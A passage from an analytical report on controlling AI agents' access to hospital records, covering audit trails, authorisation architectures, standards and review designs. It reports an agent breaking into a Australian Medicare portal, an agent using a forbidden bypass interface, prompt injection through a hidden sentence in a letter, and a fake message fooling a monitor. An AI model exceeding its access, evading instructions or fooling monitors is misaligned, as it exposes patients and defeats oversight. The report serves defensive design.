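| Did a person or an agent open the record? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which agent was it? | No | Only if one agent uses the account | Yes |
| Did the resident ask for the sister's record? | No | No | No |

In all three arrangements, the agent reads the record in the main record system. In *EHR-MCP* (2025), a research agent at Keio University in Japan instead queried a data warehouse that the hospital updated from its record system every 24 hours. The study was retrospective and did not affect patients' care. If a hospital used the same design for daily work, the agent's reading would appear in any log the warehouse kept, but not in the main access log. Nottingham's first audits missed people because they did not cover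 every system, and an audit could overlook a copy made for agents in the same way.

### What the agent's trail adds

Answering the last question in the table takes more than an access log. An agent can leave a fuller trail of the instruction it received, each tool call it made, the documents it retrieved and the answer it gave. In the example, the trail would show that Dr Lee asked about one patient and that the agent searched for the sister after reading the cardiology letter. Dr Lee could then answer the sister's complaint truthfully, and the hospital could change the agent's permissions instead of disciplining her.

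Scout logs every task with the user, the patient, the response and the citations. Yeh and colleagues used a language model to sort the tasks by purpose from the wording of the instructions, which a log of human access doesn't contain. They classed 92.5% as direct care, 2.1% as research and 1.1% as administration, and could infer no purpose for 3.1%.

The user's instruction is still weak evidence that the access was proper. A neighbour snooping on a patient could type "Summarise this admission" just as the patient's doctor would. Scout's users agree to a notice that Duke logs their use, so a careful snooper would word the request like ordinary work. The hospital therefore has to check whether the user has a treatment relationship with the patient.

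Storing the agent's answer also helps show how much the user learned. An agent can read a document and include its contents in a summary, so the user can learn what is in the document without opening it. A log of the user's own clicks, like the one Bravis relied on in court, would then understate what the user learned.

The trail can also help to find the source of a bad instruction. Suppose the cardiology letter came from outside the hospital and someone had hidden a sentence in it telling the agent to fetch the sister's record, an attack called prompt injection. The access log would show a legitimate doctor and agent, but the trail would also show that the agent read the letter just before it searched for the sister. That order doesn't prove the letter caused the search, but the hospital could test this by running the request several times with and without the letter.

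Hospitals can also trace one fault across many users, which is much harder when nurses pick up a bad habit from a colleague. Scout lets clinicians save an instruction and reuse it, and every use carries the saved instruction's identifier. If one of the 752 saved instructions turned out to retrieve too much, Duke could list everyone who had used it and every patient affected.

An agent can also write a reason for each access, for example that it opened the sister's record to confirm the family history. This reason needs to be checked, like the reason a doctor types into an override window. The language model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output, so it may sound plausible but be wrong. Shah and colleagues analysed 719 ChatEHR summaries and estimated that each contained an average of 0.73 statements with no support in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. In the pilot,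 the errors included putting events in the wrong order and attributing actions to the wrong person, and an auditor needs to know who did what and in what order.

A manual review of 187 claims made by Scout found no fabricated content, so the risk varies with the system and with how researchers measure it. Both checks covered clinical content, not how accurately an agent explains its own actions. Even an accurate reason may not justify the access. The agent may really have read another patient's record to confirm the family history, but Dr Lee had not asked it to read that record.

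The tool calls are better evidence if software outside the model records them. Stanford sends all requests to its language models through one gateway, which logs them. Duke's reviewers wanted Scout's log to be independently verifiable, so the team copied instructions and responses into a separate log system that the university uses for protected health information. That copy needs its own access controls and auditing, because someone who can search it can read about patients without opening their records.

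A log kept for engineers may not be enough for an auditor. Stanford's automations log response times, the amount of text processed and error codes, which help engineers check whether a job ran properly. To answer a patient's question about access to their records, the hospital would also need to know which parts of which records the job read and who approved the job.

### Four designs for authorising agents

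An audit trail shows what an agent did, but the hospital must also decide what the agent may do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the system should make that decision each time an agent calls a tool, instead of giving the agent broad permission at the start. They hold that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They find that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements.

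For each tool call, their scheme records who passed authority to whom, the operation, its target, the limits on the task, and the evidence available for a later audit. If Dr Lee's request included the limit "this patient only", the system would refuse to open the sister's record. The log entry would also let an auditor check whether the refusal was correct. If nobody had recorded the limit, neither the software nor the auditor could tell whether the agent had exceeded it.

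Surapani and colleagues base this proposal on a review of 89 sources and apply it to three possible configurations. They consider the problem unsolved, and one of the main gaps they identify is the lack of limits on what an agent can accumulate through many actions that are each permitted. Such limits are difficult to set in a hospital because some tasks, like the hospice screening, require reading 600 charts.

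*Sovereign Execution Broker*, by He and Yu (2026), describes a system in which the agent holds no credentials. The agent proposes a change, and a separate service checks the proposal and signs a certificate for that change alone. A broker then checks that the certificate matches the request, that nobody has revoked the certificate, and that conditions have not changed since it was signed. If all three checks pass, the broker creates a short-lived credential, makes the change itself and signs a record of the outcome.

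He and Yu place break-glass identities outside the agent's path, with separate authentication, authorisation and audit. Under this design, an agent could not declare an emergency to get past a refusal. A person would have to do that and answer for it. The risks that He and Yu list include malicious emergency overrides by administrators.

The researchers built a working prototype and tested it on Amazon's cloud service and on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. The tests measured delays, how quickly a revocation took effect, and security when the researchers introduced faults, but did not involve patient records. The broker controls only changes to records, so in the example it could stop the agent from filing the note but not from reading the sister's record. Most snooping involves reading, so a hospital would have to extend the broker to cover that too.

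Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, designed a similar separation for robots. A layer outside the agent checks each action against a policy, monitors the robot as it acts, and can interrupt the action or hand control to a person. The rules depend on the setting, so an action the robot may take freely in a simulation may need approval when people are nearby. A hospital could likewise let an agent read the current patient's test results freely but require a clinician's approval before it opens anyone else's record.

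In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It was less reliable when conditions changed during a task, and the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of those cases, compared with 100% without the layer. Because these rates come from simulated robots, they do not predict how often such a layer would catch improper access to a record. But they suggest that it is easier to block a forbidden request than to notice when a permitted one has gone wrong.

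*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) studies systems in which a trained model decides some access requests. A small fixed program, called a shield, enforces a list of absolute refusals that the model cannot change. The full version allows five decisions: refuse, permit, permit with monitoring, permit temporarily, and refer upwards. Monitoring and temporary permission are, in effect, forms of "permit with obligations" from section two.

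The main experiment tested the list of refusals. One of the researchers and three language models each turned plain-language restrictions into refusal rules for five published policies. Depending on the writer, 50% to 70% of the rules based on an explicit restriction refused at least one request that the full policy allowed. Unchecked, the lists would have blocked 16% to 78% of all the access the policies granted. The error almost always arose because another rule in the policy granted the access.

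A hospital could easily make the same mistake with an agent. Someone might read the rule that only the genetics group may open genetic reports and miss a second rule that lets the ordering doctor open them. The agent would refuse proper requests, and staff would look for a way round it. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's method of testing each refusal rule against the whole policy would catch the error before the agent was used.

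Their evidence on overrides is much thinner. Break-glass access appears only in a policy they invented to demonstrate their method, and they say this part does not support any claim of robustness. In their analysis, an incomplete audit log leads directly to undetected overrides, because the log only records events and cannot block them.

### Standards in progress

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to ask how organisations should identify agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) is not a standard, and was open for comment until 2 April. It asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should expire with the task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. It also asks about auditing and non-repudiation, which means having evidence that stops someone from later denying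 what they did. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would examine how to trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the permission.

The project's scope could leave out some hospital tools. ExecutiveGov reports that the project excludes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and a language model answers from them. A simple chart summariser works this way. It may only read records, but privacy officers look for records that were read without a good reason.

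The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) introduces an authorisation profile for each deployed agent, which defines the conditions under which the agent may act. For the hospice screening, the profile could name the patient group, the parts of the record the agent may read and the manager responsible.

In health care, the most specific guidance comes from HL7, which develops FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health data. Its *AI Transparency on FHIR*, marked for trial use, explains how to label data that an AI system has produced or changed. The basic label doesn't show whether a clinician was involved or reviewed the result, so HL7 has defined further codes for that. A fuller provenance record can identify the model and include its input and output. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) advertised an August demonstration of the guide that included a live rollout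 in German outpatient care.

In the example, HL7's labels would mark the admission note as the agent's work, and the provenance record could list the sister's cardiology note as a source. But the guide covers producing and altering data, so if the agent had read the sister's record and written nothing, there would be nothing new to label, and the hospital would depend on its access log. HIPAA's Security Rule already allows software to hold access rights, so an American hospital can give an agent its own identity in that log without waiting for a new standard.

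## Whether later review can govern an AI agent

Once an agent has its own identity in the access log, a hospital could supervise it much as it supervises a nurse, by giving it wide permission to read records and checking for misuse afterwards. There are good arguments for this, but it depends on several facts about nurses that may not be true of software.

### The case for wide access

Suppose Dr Lee, the resident in section seven, asks an agent to find out why her patient is confused. Nobody can turn that request into a list of permitted documents, because the cause might be in a psychiatric note, a pharmacy entry or a letter from another hospital, and the agent can find out which only by reading them. Van den Bosch's remark that "need to know" is not an algorithm applies to tasks as well as to doctors.

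Language models don't yet reliably identify which permissions a task needs. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a study in which leading models left out some permissions that the work required and granted others that were sensitive or never used. Making the models more cautious would have reduced the sensitive and unused grants, but the models would have left out more of the permissions they needed.

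The hospital could instead ask Dr Lee to approve each document before the agent opens it. If the agent opens 30 documents per task and she gives it 20 tasks in a shift, she will get 600 requests. Answering them at five seconds each would take 50 minutes, and five seconds is too short to judge a request. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant approval leads to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. Norwegian hospital staff reacted to their overrides in much the same way.

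A reviewer also has more evidence when an agent has read a record than when a person has, because the agent's audit trail can include the instruction it received. The hospital can check that instruction without telephoning a ward or asking someone to remember a few minutes' work from two years ago.

### Undoing an agent's mistakes

*GoEX* (Patil et al., 2024) makes the general argument for later review of agents. When it was published, people usually checked a model's proposed code or command before running it. The paper argues that an action is often easier to judge by its result, so the system should let the agent act and then have a person validate the outcome.

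An open-source prototype covered requests to web services, changes to databases and changes to files. It had an undo function, which let a person reverse a result they disliked, and damage confinement, which limited what an irreversible action could affect. This design is close to Povey's optimistic security of 1999, with a language model in place of the employee.

Developers have since documented how agents' actions are recorded far better than how they can be reversed. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and other sources on agents, all from 2020 or later. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only two clearly described recovery after a wrong action. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail, and developers may have recovery tools that they don't describe. Even so, someone choosing an agent could seldom tell from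 its public documents whether its mistakes were reversible.

Some later designs have returned to checking actions before they happen. For example, the broker described by He and Yu verifies each change before making it, and Zabolotnii proposes that certain failed checks should always block an agent.

### An identity that stays the same

Retrospective audit needs an actor whom the reviewer can identify. An entry that lists both the agent and the person it acted for is enough on the day of the access, but may not be three months later. A nurse who opened a record in March is still the same person in June, but the supplier may have replaced the model behind AGENT07 in April, and the hospital may have rewritten its instructions in May. A reviewer who reruns the March task in June would then be testing a different agent.

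Zabolotnii's proposed record therefore includes the versions of the software component, the rules and the context, and a digital fingerprint of the input. With those details and a separate number for each task, the hospital can identify the actor about as well as it can an employee.

### Records exposed before discovery

Speed is a harder condition to meet. If an actor keeps opening records improperly until someone notices, then

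records exposed = rate × delay.

Suppose an employee opens 40 records a day and an AI agent opens 10,000 an hour. If each is caught after one day, the employee will have exposed 40 records and the agent 240,000. To limit the agent to 40, the hospital would have to change its audit so that it could stop the agent within 14.4 seconds. The Kaiser employee opened 2,756 people's records over about eight years. At the assumed rate, the agent would open that many in less than 17 minutes.

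High volume makes an agent easier to detect. Suppose the hospital reviews a random 1% of accesses. A nurse who opens her former husband's record three times has about a 3% chance of having any of those accesses reviewed. If an agent opens 10,000 records an hour, all improperly, the first access selected for review will on average be its hundredth, which it reaches in 36 seconds. But if that entry waits a day for a reviewer, the agent opens another 240,000 records. Halving the wait would prevent 120,000 of these accesses, whereas doubling the sample to 2% would prevent only about 50.

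Human reviewers can't shorten the wait for review enough without software. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each access can judge 96 in an eight-hour day. If agents make 240,000 accesses a day, software would have to settle all but one in every 2,500 for one reviewer to keep up.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from cybernetics, the study of control. Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces. The paper expresses this as a condition an organisation can test: the variety that people can handle, multiplied by the help they get from tools, must at least match the peak variety of the agents' behaviour.

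Telukunta and colleagues, who have run agents in large companies, also propose reducing an agent's freedom as its errors accumulate. They borrow the idea from software operations, where an "error budget" sets how much a service may fail in a given period. For example, a hospital might allow an agent five improper accesses a month and then require approval for each new patient's record. This limits harm only if the hospital counts the errors quickly. With a one-day delay, the agent could make 240,000 improper accesses before the hospital began requiring approval.

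### The Medicare statistics portal

An incident in Australia shows how long discovery can take. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's universal health insurance, Medicare. Researchers could look up aggregate statistics on the site, which did not hold individual patients' records.

The agent used an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. The agent's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding them.

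Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got the Medicare portal's server to carry out instructions sent through the public page, without an account or password. It read program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server.

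| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 15 September | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

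OpenAI did not record the incident until more than half of the 88 days before the shutdown had passed. The company was reviewing past training and evaluation runs because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The government's systems had not detected the access, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an October hearing that the breach might not have been discovered without the company's email.

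Another 29 days passed between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email. The company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon later told the hearing that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where Services Australia noticed it about 36 hours later. The agency then spent four days confirming the flaw and deciding to take the site offline.

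As far as anyone has reported, the delay did not increase the number of files this agent read. According to the timeline, the break-in happened between about four and five in the morning, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had established ongoing access. Multiplying rate by delay therefore overstates the exposure when an agent stops by itself. The delay still did harm because it left the same flaw open to anyone else who found it.

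The incident is much weaker evidence about wide permission with later review because, unlike a nurse who misuses her login, this agent never had permission to open the files. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government sites in unauthorised ways. One break-in by an unreleased model also can't show how often a finished product would misuse access that a hospital had granted it.

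OpenAI's response combined prevention with faster review. It blocked live internet access in these research environments and had its models use stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called staff for an urgent review. IT-Online reports this claim without an independent test.

### Punishing an actor with no career

By the calculation in section five, snooping stops being worthwhile once the audit probability reaches G/(G + L), where G is the gain from an unaudited look and L is the loss from an audited one. An agent has no job, savings or professional registration to lose, so its L is zero and the threshold is G/G, or 100%. If an agent weighs gains and losses this way at all, only the certainty of detection would deter it.

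Correcting an agent can prevent some of the improper access that fear prevents among employees. The American hospital in section five emailed 219 staff, but each email reached only one person, and other employees could still make the same mistake. If a hospital finds that an agent follows family links into relatives' records, it can block that step in every copy with one change.

Until the hospital finds the fault, though, every copy of the agent has it. Suppose 500 clinicians each give the agent 20 tasks a day, and one task in a hundred leads it to open a relative's record. That is 100 improper accesses a day, though each clinician would see only about one a week. The correction also has to be reliable. A new instruction to the agent may work in most cases, but a permission that excludes relatives' records works even when the model fails to follow the instruction.

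The company or hospital that operates the agent does have something to lose. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of the Medicare incident, and its *Terms of Reference* covered whether current offences, liabilities and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), it did not release the review's findings, but the recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence.

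News reports disagree about how much the Australian government had decided. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* states that AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) says the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting requirements but set no rule or start date. The wording quoted by Bot Mutiny, "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", supports EconoTimes' account. However, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that national AI standards due by the end of the year would require companies to notify the government of incidents.

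OpenAI will probably escape punishment for the June access. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that federal police had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, but no investigation or court has tested that claim. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the incident raised the question of whether the agent had broken the law.

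Heavier penalties could discourage operators from looking for incidents, just as a hospital has little financial reason to hire a reviewer who finds snooping. Suppose an operator would pay $10 million if someone else exposed an incident, and thinks there is a 5% chance of that. Staying silent would cost it $500,000 on average, so reporting would save money only if the penalty after a report were below $500,000. Head Topics mentions that companies reporting on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. The law would also have to penalise operators that never search their logs, since they can't report incidents they haven't found.

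### How much harm one act can do

Hospitals can tolerate later review of staff partly because a single look at a record does limited harm. A look by an agent may do even less, because a hospital can delete the agent's working copy, while an employee who has read a neighbour's diagnosis will remember it. Some systems, such as Duke's Scout, keep no memory of a task. If the agent opens the sister's record and the hospital deletes the contents before anyone sees the draft note, the hospital has largely undone the kind of disclosure that Povey had no way to undo.

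Deleting the agent's answer works only if no one has read it and the supplier has kept no copy. Deletion also conflicts with the audit, because the trail a reviewer uses may contain the same diagnosis. The hospital could keep the list of documents the agent opened and delete their text from the trail sooner.

An agent that can also write and send can do much more harm in one act. If Stanford's hospice screening could email its results, one wrong address would disclose up to 40 patients who may be near death, and no later review could retrieve the message. Shi and DiFranzo say that approval comes too late if it follows a payment, a message or a change to a record. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view of compensation in *I v. Finland*. The condition of bounded harm is therefore met when an agent reads within limits or makes changes that staff can reverse, but not when it discloses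 information outside the hospital.

### A log the agent cannot reach

Nurses can open records but can't normally edit the access log. An agent that can run commands on a server might be able to do both. Nobody has reported that the Medicare agent changed a log, but it did run commands and write files on a system it had no right to enter.

A hospital can protect the log by having separate software write it on a system the agent has no credentials for. Zabolotnii adds a rule that if a step is missing from the log, the agent must not take any action that depends on it. Applied to a human clinician, that rule could delay urgent care because of a logging fault, but an agent can wait while the clinician opens the patient's record herself.

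A complete log is harder to guarantee. Zabolotnii describes an open-source agent that found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. It then saved the method for reuse. If a hospital logs only the route it meant an agent to use, the log will miss access by any other route. The database that holds the records should therefore do the logging, because every route to the records goes through it.

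People can draw the wrong conclusion from even a good log at first. OpenAI reported in an email on 10 September that there was no evidence the Medicare agent had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI issued a statement that listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Either the first search missed them or the company had changed what it counted as credentials.

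### Telling proper reading from improper

A reviewer who knows the agent's task can check each access against it, which is easier than guessing why a nurse opened a record. Dr Lee asked about one patient, so the sister's record was outside the task. Many cases will be less clear, even with a detailed audit trail. OpenAI's agents also used an exposed access key to query the reporting system of a Victorian health agency. OpenAI had its own record of the activity but said it was unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles had days earlier described the activity there and on two other sites as apparently "entirely normal".

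Fast review also has to be mostly automatic, and software can only recognise the problems its designers thought of. Zabolotnii tested a set of strict checks on invented cases in which a coding agent wanted to write a file. When a model from another company wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks, 79 of them contained a fault that should have stopped the agent, and the checks let 35 of those through. Changing how the system combined the results didn't help, because no check looked for the faults that got through. These were coding tasks, so the 44% failure rate doesn't carry over to patient records, but a hospital should expect its first set of checks to miss some faults.

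Text that the agent reads or writes can also mislead the reviewing software. In a research system Zabolotnii cites, a fake user message reduced the average suspicion score for a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7 out of 10.

Later review is more useful when the reviewer is independent of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation and the check of its own work. Of their 63 sources, only four clearly described an independent validator, and only one clearly described a way for affected people to challenge an action. The Bravis patient recognised a name that meant nothing to the hospital's auditor. Similarly, a patient who can see that an agent opened her record while working on her sister's case could notice something that no software had flagged.

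False positives do less harm with agents than with staff. A hospital that wrongly suspects a nurse may suspend her for months, but it would only have to pause an agent. The hospital can therefore stop an agent on weaker evidence than it would need to accuse an employee.

### A mixed arrangement

The conditions hold well enough for some of an agent's work and badly for the rest, so the hospital should treat different acts differently.

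| What the agent wants to do | Control |
|---|---|
| Read the current patient's record for its task | Allow it, and have software review each access within seconds |
| Open more patients' records than the task's cap allows | Stop until a person raises the cap |
| Open a blocked or flagged record | Require a clinician to use her own override |
| Make a change that staff can reverse | Save the old version, allow the change and review it |
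| Send data outside the hospital or do anything else irreversible | Require a person to approve the exact content first |

The agent gets wide permission to read for its task because nobody can list the right documents in advance. A cap on patients per task then limits the harm if the software reviewer misses something. With a cap of five, a misled agent exposes at most five patients in that task, even if nobody looks at the log for a month. But 2,000 tasks an hour with five patients each would still expose 10,000 patients an hour, so the hospital also needs daily caps for each user and each agent. Surapani and colleagues identified this accumulation of permitted actions as an unsolved problem. A hospital can set the caps from past use and give a task such as hospice screening its own cap of 600 charts.

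Each control also has to work on its own. Suppose a hospital gives an agent's action 0.4 risk points for having no link to the patient, 0.4 for unusual volume and 0.4 for an outside recipient, and blocks any action that scores 0.6 or more. An agent that sends one current patient's record to a newspaper scores 0.4 and is allowed to proceed. The hospital could lower the threshold to 0.4, but then any one of the three signs would block the action, just as three separate rules would.

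Zabolotnii proves more generally that, when each signal is either present or absent, the score and the separate rules agree in every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. In his first test, which took its weights and threshold from a published example, the score let through 56 of 63 cases that the system should have blocked. When he retuned the score with hindsight, it matched the separate rules exactly.

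Approval needs its own rules. Zabolotnii would tie each approval to the exact version the person reviewed. If Dr Lee approves a letter to an outside cardiologist and the agent then adds the sister's diagnosis, her approval lapses. If no qualified person is free before the deadline, the agent must defer the action or stop, and the system must never treat silence as consent.

A person should control the override because an override window does little to stop software. The window requires a reason, which a language model can always supply. The Medicare agent also kept looking for a way in after the site denied it access, so a hospital can't assume that a warning will stop an agent.

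Refusing an agent also usually does less harm than refusing a doctor. By the rule in section one, the hospital should allow a request when pH > (1 − p)D, where p is the chance that the request is legitimate, H is the harm of a wrongful refusal and D is the harm of an improper look. Suppose p = 0.9 and D = 200, so the right side is 20. If refusing a doctor in an emergency has H = 100, the left side is 90, and the hospital should grant her access. If the hospital refuses an agent, the doctor can read the record herself, so H might be only 5. The left side is then 4.5, and the hospital should refuse. This reasoning fails if the hospital comes to depend on agents so heavily that no doctor has time to read the record.

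### Costs and approval fatigue

The arrangement needs software to review every access and people to handle the cases it can't resolve. If agents make 240,000 accesses a day and the software refers 0.1% of them, reviewers get 240 alerts. At five minutes each, these take 20 hours of work a day, and more if some arrive at night. The hospital could instead slow the agents to a tenth of that rate, which would reduce the load to 24 alerts and two hours of work a day. Some tasks would take longer, but hospice screening can run overnight.

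Storing everything and reviewing it later can cost more than prompt review. According to Information Age, OpenAI said the week before the October hearing that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. No hospital has agent logs of that size, so the figure can't be used to estimate a hospital's costs.

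Approval fatigue could return even if approval is needed only when data leave the hospital, because hospitals send letters to family doctors, insurers and other hospitals all day. Approving a discharge letter adds little work, since the approval can replace the signature a clinician already puts on it. But an agent that writes insurance appeals could produce hundreds of approval requests that nobody had to handle before. Shi and DiFranzo recommend saving human attention for acts that are consequential, hard to reverse or uncertain, or that affect people other than the user. A letter to an insurer meets at least two of those tests, so following their advice wouldn't keep the number of requests small.

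Under that pressure, a manager may grant standing approval for whole classes of letter, as Sørlandet hospital widened permissions when staff found the overrides cumbersome. Standing approval is reasonable for letters to the family doctor named in the patient's record, because software can check the recipient and limit the content to a discharge summary. But if the approval covered anything addressed to an insurer, one faulty instruction could send out thousands of records.

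To test whether clinicians still catch errors, the hospital could add a few deliberately wrong requests, which software would block from being sent, and count how many of these requests clinicians approve. If they approve most of them, the approvals offer little protection, and adding another confirmation window won't help. The hospital would have to reduce the number of requests. For example, if a clinician can properly review ten requests in a shift and each agent produces five, she can supervise two agents.
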